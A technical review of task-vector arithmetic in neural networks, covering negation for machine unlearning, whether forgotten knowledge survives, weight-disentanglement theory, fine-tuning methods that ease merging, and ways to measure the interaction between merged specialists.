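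Subtracting only the remaining layers reduced harmful answers more than subtracting the full task vector, but the comparison isn't exact because Chen and colleagues used a scaling coefficient of 1.0 for LATA and 0.8 for the full vector. The German model's rating fell from 3.60 to 2.57, which contradicts their statement that every model's rating fell below 2. The models did about as well on tests in their own languages as before.

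It is less clear that LATA separates tasks from instruction following. The combined vector is the instruction vector plus the task vector, so if fine-tuning on the task barely changed a layer, the two vectors in step 3 will point almost the same way, whatever the small change contains. Even if the task vector is perpendicular to the instruction vector, and so shares nothing with it, their sum has a similarity above 0.95 with the instruction vector whenever the task vector is less than about a third as long. LATA may therefore be selecting the layers that the task changed most. Still, the experiment suggests that subtracting a small part of a task vector can achieve most of the effect of subtracting all of it.

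The results for addition are similarly ambiguous. When Chen and colleagues merged three specialists based on Google's Gemma 2, LATA gave a perplexity of 10.4, compared with 11.9 for plain task arithmetic, and slightly better scores on all three tasks. But this version of LATA multiplies the layers by weights that rise evenly from near 0 to 1, so on average it applies only about half of each task vector. Part of the improvement could come from this smaller change to the model.

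### Negation compared with other unlearning methods

Machine unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as though it had never seen certain data. The ideal result is a model retrained without those data, but retraining a large model for every removal request takes too much compute. Subtracting a task vector is a shortcut that needs less compute.

*Unmerge* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) compared several shortcuts with retraining. The paper trained an image classifier on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and then tried to remove groups of five related classes, such as trees. After negation, the classifier recognised only 2.3% of images from the forgotten classes, but its test accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 80.5% for retraining. SalUn, which trains the model on wrong labels for the unwanted images, matched the test accuracy of retraining but still recognised 6.1% of the forgotten images. Negation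 took 4 seconds and SalUn took 112.

Tang and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to overlap. Trees share features with other classes, so subtracting the vector that strengthens the model's recognition of trees also changes how the model handles those classes. Their method, Unmerge, limits the overlap. In each layer, it finds the main directions that the forgotten classes activate, then subtracts the part of the model's weight change that acts on them. It subtracts less in directions that the remaining classes also use. The best version for this classifier recognised 0.1% of the forgotten images and reached a test accuracy of 79.3%.

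The overlap was greatest in the early layers, which detect general features such as edges and textures. When the first 35 convolutional layers were left unchanged, the model still forgot the unwanted classes, and its accuracy on the remaining classes improved by 2 to 5 points. However, Unmerge works on concepts, because it relies on what the unwanted examples have in common. When Tang and colleagues tried to remove random individual images instead of whole classes, no method they tested produced a model that behaved like one retrained without them.

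In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when removal requests keep arriving. They used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, and tried to remove knowledge of four authors at a time from a small language model. The table shows how closely the model's answers about the latest four authors matched the correct ones, followed by a combined score for its remaining abilities. Wuerkaixi and colleagues treat a match of about 0.35 as sufficient forgetting.

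| Method | Match, first request | Match, fifth request | Abilities after one request | Abilities after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Negation | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| NPO | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| WAGLE | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| ALKN | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

NPO is a form of gradient ascent whose steps shrink during training, and WAGLE changes only the weights that matter most for forgetting and for keeping other knowledge. The versions of gradient ascent and NPO in the table also trained on data the model was supposed to keep. ALKN is Wuerkaixi and colleagues' refinement of negation. Of the existing methods that brought the match below 0.35 on the fifth request, plain negation preserved the most ability. Some others preserved more but forgot less. After five requests, negation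 had still reduced the original ability score by over 40%.

Negation's advantage over gradient ascent comes partly from its training loss. For each word, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct word. Gradient ascent pushes p towards 0, where the loss grows without limit, while negation starts by fine-tuning the model to push p towards 1, where the loss approaches 0 and training settles down. Wuerkaixi and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, a simple classifier. This stability applies only to the fine-tuning, so subtracting the vector with a large coefficient can still severely damage the model.

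When negation is repeated to forget several sets of authors, forgetting one set also weakens the model's knowledge of similar authors. A later request may therefore target data the model has already partly forgotten. The correct words then have low probabilities, which produce large gradients. Fine-tuning on this data can change the weights more, so negation subtracts a larger change even though there is less to forget. ALKN counters this problem by setting easier training targets for partly forgotten data and steering the changes for successive requests towards different weights.

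### Erased, or only less expressed?

We can't tell from low scores on the unwanted task whether subtraction removed the knowledge. For example, a model that starts refusing harmful requests after subtraction may still contain the information needed to answer them.

To test whether subtracting a task vector removes knowledge from a model, it is better to check whether the knowledge returns after further training that doesn't supply it than to add the vector back. Adding the vector back restores the original model exactly, but so does reversing any other change to the weights, and the vector itself could be carrying the missing information.

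Experiments on other unlearning methods suggest that forgotten information often survives in the weights. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on questions in the same format as the forgotten ones, but about different people or things, can bring the forgotten answers back. Fine-tuning on questions about the same people or things in a different format did not. Because the new questions don't contain the forgotten answers, some of that information must have remained in the weights. The difference between the two results also suggests that unlearning had partly suppressed a way of answering, which the new examples restored.

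*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) tested a language model with 6 billion weights after unlearning by gradient ascent. Retraining brought one score back to 78.21, 0.69 below the original. Special prompts, jailbreaks, examples placed in the prompt and lower numerical precision all failed to recover the knowledge. So this kind of unlearning may keep information from people who can only prompt a model but offer much less protection against people who can retrain it.

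Experiments on image classifiers give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) froze the main part of a classifier after unlearning and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on its internal features. The probe recognised forgotten classes with an average accuracy of 85% to 88%, compared with 88% for the original model. But general visual features can help distinguish classes a model has never seen, so a high score doesn't prove that the model retained information about the forgotten images. The fair comparison is with a probe trained the same way on a model retrained without those classes.

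Forgotten knowledge can even return without anyone trying to recover it. *CATA* (2026) identifies this as a central problem when removal requests arrive one after another, since a later edit can bring back what an earlier one suppressed. The method calculates each request's task vector from the same base model, removes its smallest changes, and negates it. It keeps these vectors and recombines them whenever a new request arrives.

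There is some evidence that negation does more than hide answers. After five requests in the TOFU experiment, Wuerkaixi and colleagues compared each model's predictions about the forgotten authors with those of a model retrained without them. Negation raised the similarity score, where higher is better, from about 10⁻¹⁷ before unlearning to 0.04. Gradient ascent raised it further, to 0.10, even though it had wrecked the model's other abilities, so a good score doesn't show that a method removed only the right knowledge. It also doesn't show whether the knowledge would return.

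The clearest sign that knowledge survives negation is still the CLIP model that did far worse than chance on handwritten digits. A more direct test would be to negate a language model's knowledge of some TOFU authors, fine-tune it on similar questions about different authors, and then ask it about the original authors again.

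## When does adding weights add behaviours?

The effects of two task vectors add if and only if the interaction between them is zero. The interaction is always zero in a model whose output is linear in its weights, and close to zero in any smooth model if the weight changes are small enough. Even then, the merge can be poor, because side effects also add. Experiments on image models suggest that pre-training does much to keep the effects of different tasks separate, and that some fine-tuning methods separate them more than others. Existing theorems, however, describe models much simpler than a language model.

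### Where interaction comes from

The straight-line approximation in the previous section is the start of a longer formula, the Taylor series. With one more term, a task vector τ changes the output for an input x as follows:

f(x, θ₀ + τ) = f(x, θ₀) + τ·g + ½ τᵀHτ + …

Here g is the gradient, written ∇f in the previous section, and H is the Hessian, a table with a row and a column for every weight. The entry in row i and column j measures how much a change in weight i alters the effect of changing weight j. The term τᵀHτ is the sum of all the entries, each multiplied by the changes in its two weights.

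Now replace τ with τ₁ + τ₂. The gradient term splits into τ₁·g and τ₂·g, and the Hessian term becomes

½ τ₁ᵀHτ₁ + ½ τ₂ᵀHτ₂ + τ₁ᵀHτ₂

The first two pieces are already there when each vector acts alone, so they cancel in the formula for interaction. What remains is

interaction = τ₁ᵀHτ₂ + terms of third order and higher

A specialist's output can therefore curve sharply along its own task vector without causing any interaction. Two task vectors interact when one changes the effect of the other.

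The smallest example is a network with two layers and one weight in each, which outputs (1 + a)(1 + b)x. In the base model a and b are zero, so the output is x. Let τ₁ raise a by 0.5 and τ₂ raise b by 0.5. Each vector alone gives 1.5x, a gain of 0.5x, so adding the gains predicts 2x. The merged model outputs 1.5 × 1.5 × x = 2.25x. The only non-zero entries of H are the two that link a with b, and both equal x. So τ₁ᵀHτ₂ = 0.5 × x × 0.5 = 0.25x, which is exactly the difference between the merged output and the prediction.

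These two vectors are perpendicular, like the interacting pair in the first section's table. Being perpendicular (τ₁·τ₂ = 0) does not imply having no interaction to second order (τ₁ᵀHτ₂ = 0), or vice versa.

Scaling both vectors down brings the merge closer to additive, because multiplying them by λ multiplies the gradient terms by λ but the interaction by λ². With λ = 0.5, the example's parts each give 1.25x, so the prediction is 1.5x, and the merge gives 1.5625x. The interaction falls from 25% of the predicted gain to 12.5%.

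The number of specialists matters too. Eight vectors form 28 pairs, and in a plain sum every pair's term has full weight. Averaging n vectors divides each pair's term by n², so the combined weight on all the pairs stays below one half for any n. This may partly explain why Hitit and colleagues found averages stable and large sums destructive, although a large sum also accumulates side effects.

### Weight disentanglement

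Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues give the formal definition of weight disentanglement. Suppose each task t has its own set of inputs Dₜ, and no input belongs to two tasks. The task vectors are disentangled if, over some range of coefficients,

f(x, θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + … + λₙτₙ) = f(x, θ₀ + λₜτₜ) when x is in Dₜ

and the merged model's output equals the base model's on inputs that belong to no task. The definition allows the output to depend on each λₜτₜ in as curved a way as it likes, so it doesn't require a linear model. It doesn't require a good one either, since a merged model can match a specialist that performs badly.

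For an input from task 1, the merged model's departure from specialist 1 splits into two parts:

f(θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) − f(θ₀ + τ₁) = [f(θ₀ + τ₂) − f(θ₀)] + interaction

The bracketed term is the side effect of τ₂ on task 1. Additivity requires only the interaction to be zero, while disentanglement requires the side effect to be zero as well.

A linear model with two weights, a and b, shows the difference. It takes two numbers, p and q, and outputs a·p + b·q. The base weights are a = b = 1, τ₁ raises a by 1, and τ₂ raises b by 1. The table applies these same vectors to two choices of inputs, and its outputs are the same for both tasks.

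| Inputs | Task 1 | Task 2 | Base | Specialist, own task | Specialist, other task | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Shared | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 |

The merged model matches both specialists when the inputs are separate. With shared inputs, the effects still add exactly (1.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 3), but the merged model overshoots both specialists by 0.5. Applying both vectors with λ = 2/3 would bring the outputs back to 2.5. This works only because each side effect pushes in the same direction as the other task's own training. If they pushed the other way, the best coefficient would be above 1.

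### Does fine-tuning stay linear?

Fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, so researchers had guessed that the weights stay within the range where the linear approximation holds, and that this is why task arithmetic works. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this guess on the three CLIP models and eight image tasks from the earlier sections. They fine-tuned the models as usual, then applied the resulting task vectors to a linearised model, f_lin, which keeps only the base model's output and the gradient term.

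This model was much less accurate on single tasks than the ordinary one. The two would have done equally well if fine-tuning had stayed linear. The next table gives the results of adding all eight vectors. Its last row comes from a different kind of training, described below.

| Model | Smallest CLIP, accuracy | Normalised | Largest CLIP, accuracy | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.4% | – | 64.4% | – |
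| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4% | 76.5% | 85.1% | 88.8% |
| Same vectors, linearised model | 57.1% | 81.9% | 75.2% | 90.0% |
| Fine-tuning of the linearised model | 76.5% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 93.5% |

Linearising the smallest model after fine-tuning lowered the merged model's accuracy by 14.3 points, so task arithmetic must also depend on the non-linear part of the network. Normalised accuracy still rose, because the specialists' accuracy fell by a larger proportion. Dividing the merged model's accuracy by its normalised accuracy gives a rough estimate of the specialists' accuracy, which fell from about 93% to about 70%.

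The result rules out the linear explanation, but it isn't evidence of large interactions. The accuracy lost through linearisation could come entirely from terms such as ½ τ₁ᵀHτ₁, which are present in each specialist alone and which a merge can preserve.

Linearised models were also better at forgetting. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues subtracted the ordinary task vectors from the smallest model, accuracy on the target task fell to 24.0%. Subtracting the same vectors in the linearised model lowered it to 14.8%, with nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet. This fits the previous section's account of negation, since a linearised model has no λ² term that would make subtraction differ from the reverse of addition.

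### Maps of the disentanglement error

To see how far from the base model disentanglement lasts, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues took pairs of tasks and varied the two coefficients separately, from −3 to 3. At each point they computed a disentanglement error:

ξ(λ₁, λ₂) = share of task 1 inputs where the merged model and θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ predict different classes + the same share for task 2 and θ₀ + λ₂τ₂

The error runs from 0 to 2. When it is plotted against λ₁ and λ₂, the ordinary CLIP model has a small region of low error around the base model, and the error grows once both coefficients exceed 1. This agrees with the usual finding that the best coefficient is below 1. The linearised model has a wider region of low error.

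The maps show side effects as well as interaction. In the interior, the error mixes the two, and they can cancel. Along the axes, it measures only side effects. For example, if λ₂ is zero, the merged model is θ₀ + λ₁τ₁, and the error is the share of task 2 inputs on which τ₁ alone changes the prediction. The linearised model allows no interaction, so its whole map shows side effects. The error counts only changes of predicted class, so it misses shifts in the output that leave the class unchanged.

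### Fine-tuning in the tangent space

Linearised models merge well relative to their specialists, but the specialists are weak because their task vectors come from ordinary fine-tuning, which optimises the non-linear model. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the linearised model itself. They call this fine-tuning in the tangent space, by analogy with the straight line that touches a curve at one point. They computed g at the base weights, trained τ to make f_lin accurate, and then added the resulting vectors inside f_lin.

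This recovered most of the specialists' lost accuracy, and the merged models beat ordinary merges by 3.4 to 5.8 points. Forgetting also improved, with the smallest model's accuracy on the target task falling to 10.9%. The advantage is less certain for the largest CLIP model. The original experiments found a gain of 3.4 points, but later papers that repeated the comparison found 1.1 and 2.1.

Even these merges perform worse than their specialists, by about 15% in normalised accuracy for the smallest model. Because the model is linear, interaction can't be the cause, so the whole shortfall comes from side effects or from a smaller coefficient chosen to limit them. We can't apply that figure to ordinary fine-tuning, where the side effects are different, but the shortfall shows that a method can eliminate interaction and still leave a good deal of interference.

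The size of the side effects in a linearised model depends on a quantity called the neural tangent kernel:

k(x, x′) = g(x)·g(x′)

This kernel measures how far a training step on input x moves the output for input x′. Fine-tuning on task 2 builds τ₂ from gradients on task 2's examples, so its side effect on task 1 is a weighted sum of kernel values between the two tasks. If gradients from different tasks are perpendicular, the sum is zero. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues prove a related condition. A linearised model can do task arithmetic if it can represent each task using only the kernel's eigenfunctions (the basic functions that it combines to form its outputs) that are zero on the other tasks' inputs. When they trained a CLIP model on aerial images and checked it on photographs of cars, the eigenfunctions it used were much stronger on the aerial images.

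The condition applies to linearised models, and the experiments above show that a CLIP model fine-tuned in the usual way isn't one. Linearisation becomes exact only as a network's layers grow infinitely wide, so it only approximates a language model, whose layers are wide but finite.

Separation between tasks appears to come from pre-training. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the addition experiment with networks of the same design but random starting weights. Specialists from the smallest network averaged 48.5%, but adding their vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network's 5.3%. The linearised version also failed, with specialists averaging 27.8% and the merge scoring 3.8%, even though their effects added perfectly. Side effects alone were enough to wipe out every skill, as in the shared-input row of the table above, but this time in a real network.

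### Conditions for a non-linear transformer

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, avoid the linear approximation. They study a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Theirs has only one layer and one attention head, the component that determines which parts of an input to combine.

An input is a set of tokens, and its label is +1 or −1. Some tokens carry the task's pattern, a vector μ of length 1, and some carry its opposite, −μ. Whichever is more common decides the label, and the remaining tokens don't affect it. The relation between two tasks is the dot product of their patterns, α = μ₁·μ₂. The tasks are aligned if α is positive, irrelevant to each other if it is zero, and contradictory if it is negative.

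Li and colleagues add the first task vector in full and the second scaled by λ, giving θ₀ + τ₁ + λτ₂. They prove that the following ranges of λ are sufficient, where β is a small error term and c is a constant between 0 and 1.

| Relation between tasks | Both tasks succeed | Task 1 succeeds, task 2 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned (α > 0) | λ ≥ 1 − α + β | 0 ≤ λ ≤ c/2, provided α < 1 − c |
| Irrelevant (α = 0) | λ ≥ 1 + β | λ ≤ 0 |
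| Contradictory (α < 0) | No suitable λ | λ from just below zero down to a limit of order −1/α² |

In all of these cases the error on task 1 can grow by |λ|β, so the coefficient can't be too large in either direction.

The condition for aligned tasks follows from the merged model's outputs. On a positive example of task 2, the output is roughly λ + α, where λ comes from task 2's own vector and α from task 1's. The training loss requires an output of at least 1, so λ must be at least about 1 − α. On task 1, the output is roughly 1 + λα, so if α is negative, a positive λ improves task 2 at the expense of task 1. The α terms are side effects that help aligned tasks and harm contradictory ones. The vectors could also interact through the attention weights, which multiply the other weights. But fine-tuning in this model already directs nearly all the attention to the relevant tokens, so adding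 a second vector from an irrelevant or aligned task changes the attention little.

Another theorem covers new tasks. If the new task's pattern is partly a mixture of patterns from irrelevant tasks, and at least one of those patterns overlaps with it, then some weighted combination of those tasks' vectors solves the new task. This gives some support to task analogies.

Li and colleagues tested the predictions on handwritten digits coloured red or green. Models had to tell odd digits from even ones, and the colour was a clue to the answer. By changing how colour related to the answer, they made two versions of the task aligned, irrelevant to each other or contradictory. The table gives accuracy on tasks 1 and 2 at the best λ for each purpose.

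| Relation | Best λ for both | Accuracy | Best λ for forgetting task 2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.2 | 95.6%, 92.5% | 0 | 95.2%, 90.5% |
| Irrelevant | 1.4 | 91.8%, 88.4% | −0.6 | 95.0%, 50.3% |
| Contradictory | 0.6 | 79.5%, 62.5% | −1.0 | 94.2%, 5.0% |

As the theory predicts, aligned tasks merged almost without loss but could not be separated, and contradictory tasks could not be combined in one model. The 5.0% in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the colours have opposite meanings in the two contradictory tasks. A model that followed task 1's colours and ignored the digits would score about 5% on task 2.

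They also tested forgetting on Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion weights. They trained it on the first two *Harry Potter* books and *Pride and Prejudice*, then subtracted a task vector for the first *Harry Potter* book. A score for how closely the model reproduced each text fell by 37% for that book, 35% for its sequel and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*. Subtraction therefore affected the similar book nearly as much as the target. The drops were in the same order for a model with 7 billion weights.

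The theory's setting is much simpler than a language model, which has dozens of layers with many heads each, predicts one of many thousands of tokens, and performs tasks that no single pattern defines. More importantly, the theory leaves out pre-training. Its base weights are random and close to zero, so the base model can't do either task. In the theorem, task 2 fails at λ = 0 because the model was never trained on it, so the failure isn't forgetting. The proofs cover the direction in which a vector pushes the model, but not the removal of knowledge that a base model already has.

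Li and colleagues' random start also seems to contradict the experiments of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, in which merging from random weights failed completely. The results probably differ because Li and colleagues build the separation into the data. Their irrelevant tasks already have perpendicular patterns, whereas a real network receives pixels or words and has to learn representations that keep tasks apart.

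### Separate features for separate tasks

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) propose in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* that pre-training separates tasks because a well-trained network uses different internal features for different tasks. They treat each column of a weight matrix as producing one feature, and call the network specialised if no two tasks rely on the same columns.

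They derive disentanglement from this by writing the side effect of τ₂ on task 1 as a sum over columns. Each term is the change τ₂ makes to a column multiplied by the sensitivity of task 1's output to that column. If task 2 uses the column, task 1 doesn't, so the sensitivity is zero. If task 2 doesn't use the column, changing it wouldn't reduce task 2's loss, so fine-tuning leaves it unchanged. Every term is therefore zero, and so is the side effect.

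The argument assumes a linearised model, which excludes interaction by assumption. It can explain why side effects are small, but it does not cover the product terms that couple layers in a deep network. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that real tasks often share features, so perfect specialisation is rare.

Liu and colleagues' evidence for specialisation is indirect. They show that specialisation would make the columns for different tasks perpendicular if the inputs to each layer are suitably normalised, and they find that nearly all the columns in a CLIP model meet at close to 90°. But the columns of a large random matrix do too, and networks with random weights can't be merged. They offer the angles only as a clue, and only for models trained effectively on varied data, but the clue is weak even for those models.

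The practical half of the paper is a method called OrthoReg, which changes fine-tuning to make the specialists easier to merge. If ΔW is the change to a weight matrix, OrthoReg adds a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = ‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

The penalty is zero when the columns of ΔW are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. Liu and colleagues argue that it reduces side effects by limiting the size of each task vector and by making vectors from different tasks more nearly perpendicular. Their proof about the angles again assumes a linearised model, and it treats the changes learned for different tasks as independent random draws. The independence assumption is least plausible for related tasks, which are also the tasks one would most expect to interfere. The argument about size is only partly right, because the penalty pushes columns shorter than 1 to grow.

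OrthoReg improves merging in practice. The table shows the results of adding eight vectors. The specialists' accuracy is a rough estimate, calculated by dividing the merged model's accuracy by its normalised accuracy.

| CLIP model and training | Merged accuracy | Normalised | Specialists (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, ordinary | 70.3% | 77.6% | 91% |
| Smallest, with OrthoReg | 73.4% | 93.9% | 78% |
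| Largest, ordinary | 84.1% | 89.2% | 94% |
| Largest, with OrthoReg | 88.2% | 100.1% | 88% |

Much of the rise to 100.1% comes from weaker specialists, although Liu and colleagues take it as a sign that task interference has almost disappeared. The merged model matches specialists that are about 6 points worse than ordinary ones, or about 12 points worse for the smallest model. The gain a user would notice is the 3 to 4 points in merged accuracy, which is worth having because OrthoReg added only 12% to the largest model's training time, compared with 78% for fine-tuning in the tangent space.

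### Training only the attention layers

Another way to make specialists easier to merge is to train less of the network. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the input, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. In *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only*, Jin, Hou and colleagues (2024) trained only the weight matrices in the attention layers. When they repeated the linearisation test, these specialists lost less accuracy than fully fine-tuned ones, so training only attention had kept the model closer to linear without forcing it to be.

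For the smallest CLIP model, the merge of eight specialists scored 78.4%, compared with 76.3% for fine-tuning in the tangent space and 70.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. For the largest, the figures were 87.9%, 85.5% and 84.4%. The individual specialists were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones, so this gain, unlike much of OrthoReg's, doesn't depend on comparing the merge with weaker specialists.

Jin and colleagues also merged seven specialists fine-tuned from a version of Google's Flan-T5 language model with about 220 million weights. The tasks included judging grammar, sentiment and whether two sentences mean the same thing. Across the seven tasks, the merged models averaged 85.3% with attention-only training, 77.8% with tangent-space training and 73.2% with ordinary fine-tuning. Attention-only training was also the fastest, taking 10 minutes compared with 41 for tangent-space training and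 18 for ordinary fine-tuning. The paper reports a single random seed for these runs, but the margins are wide.

It is less clear that attention is what matters. In a test on the smallest CLIP model, Jin and colleagues also trained the MLPs, along with the small constants called biases in both kinds of layer. The merged model still scored 77.8%, keeping nearly all of the advantage over ordinary fine-tuning. Most of that advantage must therefore come from something both versions share, perhaps the parts they both left frozen, such as the embedding and normalisation layers. The paper doesn't test those parts separately.

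Attention plays a somewhat larger role in Liu and colleagues' experiments with LoRA. After merging, the largest CLIP model scored 87.1% with LoRA on the attention layers alone, 82.0% with LoRA on the MLPs alone, and 85.4% with LoRA on both. Their best results combined attention-only training with OrthoReg, reaching 80.9% for the smallest CLIP model and 90.4% for the largest. No theorem yet explains why attention layers should stay closer to linear.

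### Tasks that share their inputs

The definition of weight disentanglement requires that no input belong to two tasks, an assumption that fits image classifiers much better than language models. Photographs of cars and handwritten digits satisfy it easily, but a request for feedback on a business plan could call on a language model's knowledge of finance, writing style, caution and tendency to flatter in a single reply.

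If someone trains one specialist to be cautious and another to be less flattering, both task vectors are supposed to change the answer to the same request. The merged model therefore can't meet the standard of disentanglement, which requires each vector to do nothing on the other's inputs. We can still test for additivity by checking whether the merged model's answer shifts by the sum of the two separate shifts.

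Even additivity applies most naturally to a single prediction. A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If a small interaction changes one early word, the merged model and its specialists have different inputs from then on. The theorems in this section cover one output for one fixed input, and they don't estimate how large the interaction is in a real language model. Researchers have to measure that directly.

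## How can the interaction between two task vectors be measured?

To measure the interaction between two task vectors, researchers run four models on the same input: the base model, the base with each vector alone, and the base with both. They use the first three to predict what the merged model would do if the vectors' effects added. The interaction is the difference between that prediction and what the merged model does. Zhu and colleagues found that a code specialist interacts more with a safety specialist than with a maths specialist, but only on some prompts. When they put the same prompts into the specialists' training format, the gap between the two pairs almost disappeared.

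### Why two models are not enough

Most evaluations compare a merged model only with the specialists that went into it. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes specialists in instruction following, maths, multilingual tasks, coding and safety from eight Llama and Gemma models, and scores the merges with a version of normalised accuracy. Song and Zheng describe a pairwise version, which subtracts the specialist's score from the merged model's. Both measures, like the disentanglement error of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, do not separate the other vector's side effect from the interaction.

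To separate side effects from interaction, we also have to test each specialist on the other's task. Suppose a base model solves 40% of a set of coding problems, a code specialist solves 60%, and a merge of the code specialist with a safety specialist solves 50%. If the safety specialist alone solves 30%, its side effect is −10 points. Adding the separate changes to the base score gives 40 + 20 − 10 = 50%, which matches the merge, so there is no interaction. If the safety specialist alone solves 40%, it has no side effect on the score. The expected score is then 60%, and the merge's entire 10-point shortfall is interaction.

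Medical researchers use the same design to test two treatments at once. In a factorial trial, patients receive treatment A, treatment B, both or neither. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, define the interaction between the treatments as

p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀

where p₁₁ is the response rate with both treatments, p₁₀ and p₀₁ are the rates with one, and p₀₀ is the rate with neither. This is the formula for interaction from the first section, with response rates in place of model outputs. Models are easier to study than patients in one respect, because the same prompt can go through all four models, whereas each patient receives only one combination of treatments.

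### From logits to an interaction ratio

Zhu and colleagues ran their main experiments on Qwen2.5, an Alibaba language model, in a version with 1.5 billion weights. They used LoRA to train specialists in maths, code, general instructions and safety, with 3,000 examples per task, and trained each specialist three times with different random seeds. They then measured the interaction between two task vectors in five steps:

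1. Rescale the task vectors to the same length. Otherwise a pair could look additive just because its vectors were short.
2. Multiply the vectors by separate coefficients, α and β, which each run from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.2. The resulting 7 × 7 grid contains the base model, 12 models with one vector and 36 merged models.
3. Give every model the same prompt and record its logits for the first token of the answer. Logits are the scores a language model gives to all the tokens in its vocabulary before it converts them into probabilities.
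4. Predict the logits of each merged model by adding the separate changes: ℓ_pred = ℓ(α, 0) + ℓ(0, β) − ℓ(0, 0). Convert these predicted logits into probabilities.
5. Measure how far the merged model's probabilities are from the prediction and how far they are from the base model's. Average each distance over 60 prompts and all 36 merged models, then divide.

The result is the interaction ratio:

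R = average JSD(merged, predicted) / average JSD(merged, base)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If m is the average of the distributions p and q, then

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)

where the sums run over all tokens. It is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no tokens in common.

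The prediction uses single-vector models with the same α and β as the merged model, so it already includes each vector's side effects and any curvature along that vector. Neither is therefore included in R as interaction.

### A two-token example

Suppose a model can answer only yes or no, with the logit for "no" fixed at 0. The table shows one prompt at one point on the grid.

| Model | Logit for "yes" | Odds of "yes" | Probability of "yes" |
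|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| First vector alone | 1.10 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Second vector alone | 1.10 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Prediction for both | 2.20 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Actual merged model | 1.39 | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Adding logits multiplies odds. The base model gives "yes" a probability of 50%, and each vector alone triples the odds. Together they should multiply the odds by nine, giving 90%, but the merged model only quadruples them, giving 80%. The divergence is 0.010 between the merged model and the prediction and 0.051 between the merged model and the base model, so the interaction ratio is about 20%.

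The ratio of 0.2 understates the error, because JSD grows roughly with the square of a small difference. The square root of 0.2 is about 0.45, so the prediction missed by almost half the distance that the merged model moved from the base. Similarly, a ratio of 0.09 means a miss of roughly 30%.

Whether two task vectors interact can depend on the scale used to measure the output. Suppose the base model answers "yes" 50% of the time and adding either vector alone raises that to 75%. If the merged model answers "yes" 90% of the time, there is no interaction in logits, but adding probabilities predicts 75% + 75% − 50% = 100%, which is ten points too high. Geneticists have the same problem. In *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) found that an interaction between genes and sex in human height vanished on a logarithmic scale,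 while a similar one in testosterone largely persisted on every scale they tried.

### Code with safety and code with maths

Zhu and colleagues mainly compare two merges that share a code specialist, one adding the safety vector and the other the maths vector. The table gives the interaction (the numerator of R) and R for four kinds of prompt.

| Prompts | Interaction, code + maths | Interaction, code + safety | R, code + maths | R, code + safety | Difference in R |
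|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.0035 | 0.0166 | 2.5% | 8.5% | +6.0 points |
| Instructions | 0.0011 | 0.0163 | 1.7% | 9.3% | +7.6 points |
| Safety | 0.0020 | 0.0192 | 4.2% | 6.2% | +2.0 points |
| Maths | 0.0023 | 0.0055 | 2.9% | 3.0% | +0.1 points |

On code prompts, the 95% interval for the difference in R runs from 4.1 to 7.9 points. On maths prompts it runs from −0.8 to 0.9, so the experiment detected no difference. The interval for safety prompts just includes zero.

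On maths prompts (the last row), the code-and-safety merge departs from its prediction more than twice as far as the code-and-maths merge, but their values of R match because the code-and-safety merge also moves 2.3 times as far from the base model. On code prompts, its interaction is 4.7 times as large, but it moves only 1.4 times as far. Dividing by total movement can also reverse a ranking. For code with safety, the interaction is largest on safety prompts, yet R is lower there than on code or instruction prompts.

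Zhu and colleagues noticed the difference between the two merges while exploring the 1.5-billion-weight model. They then specified the comparison before repeating it on other models. The next table shows, in percentage points, how much higher R was for code with safety than for code with maths.

| Model and training | Code prompts | Instruction prompts | Maths prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion, LoRA | +6.2 | +5.3 | +0.5 |
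| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion, full fine-tuning | +4.4 | +3.0 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion, LoRA | +6.0 | +7.6 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, LoRA | +9.5 | +10.6 | +2.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, LoRA | +4.9 | +5.3 | not tested |

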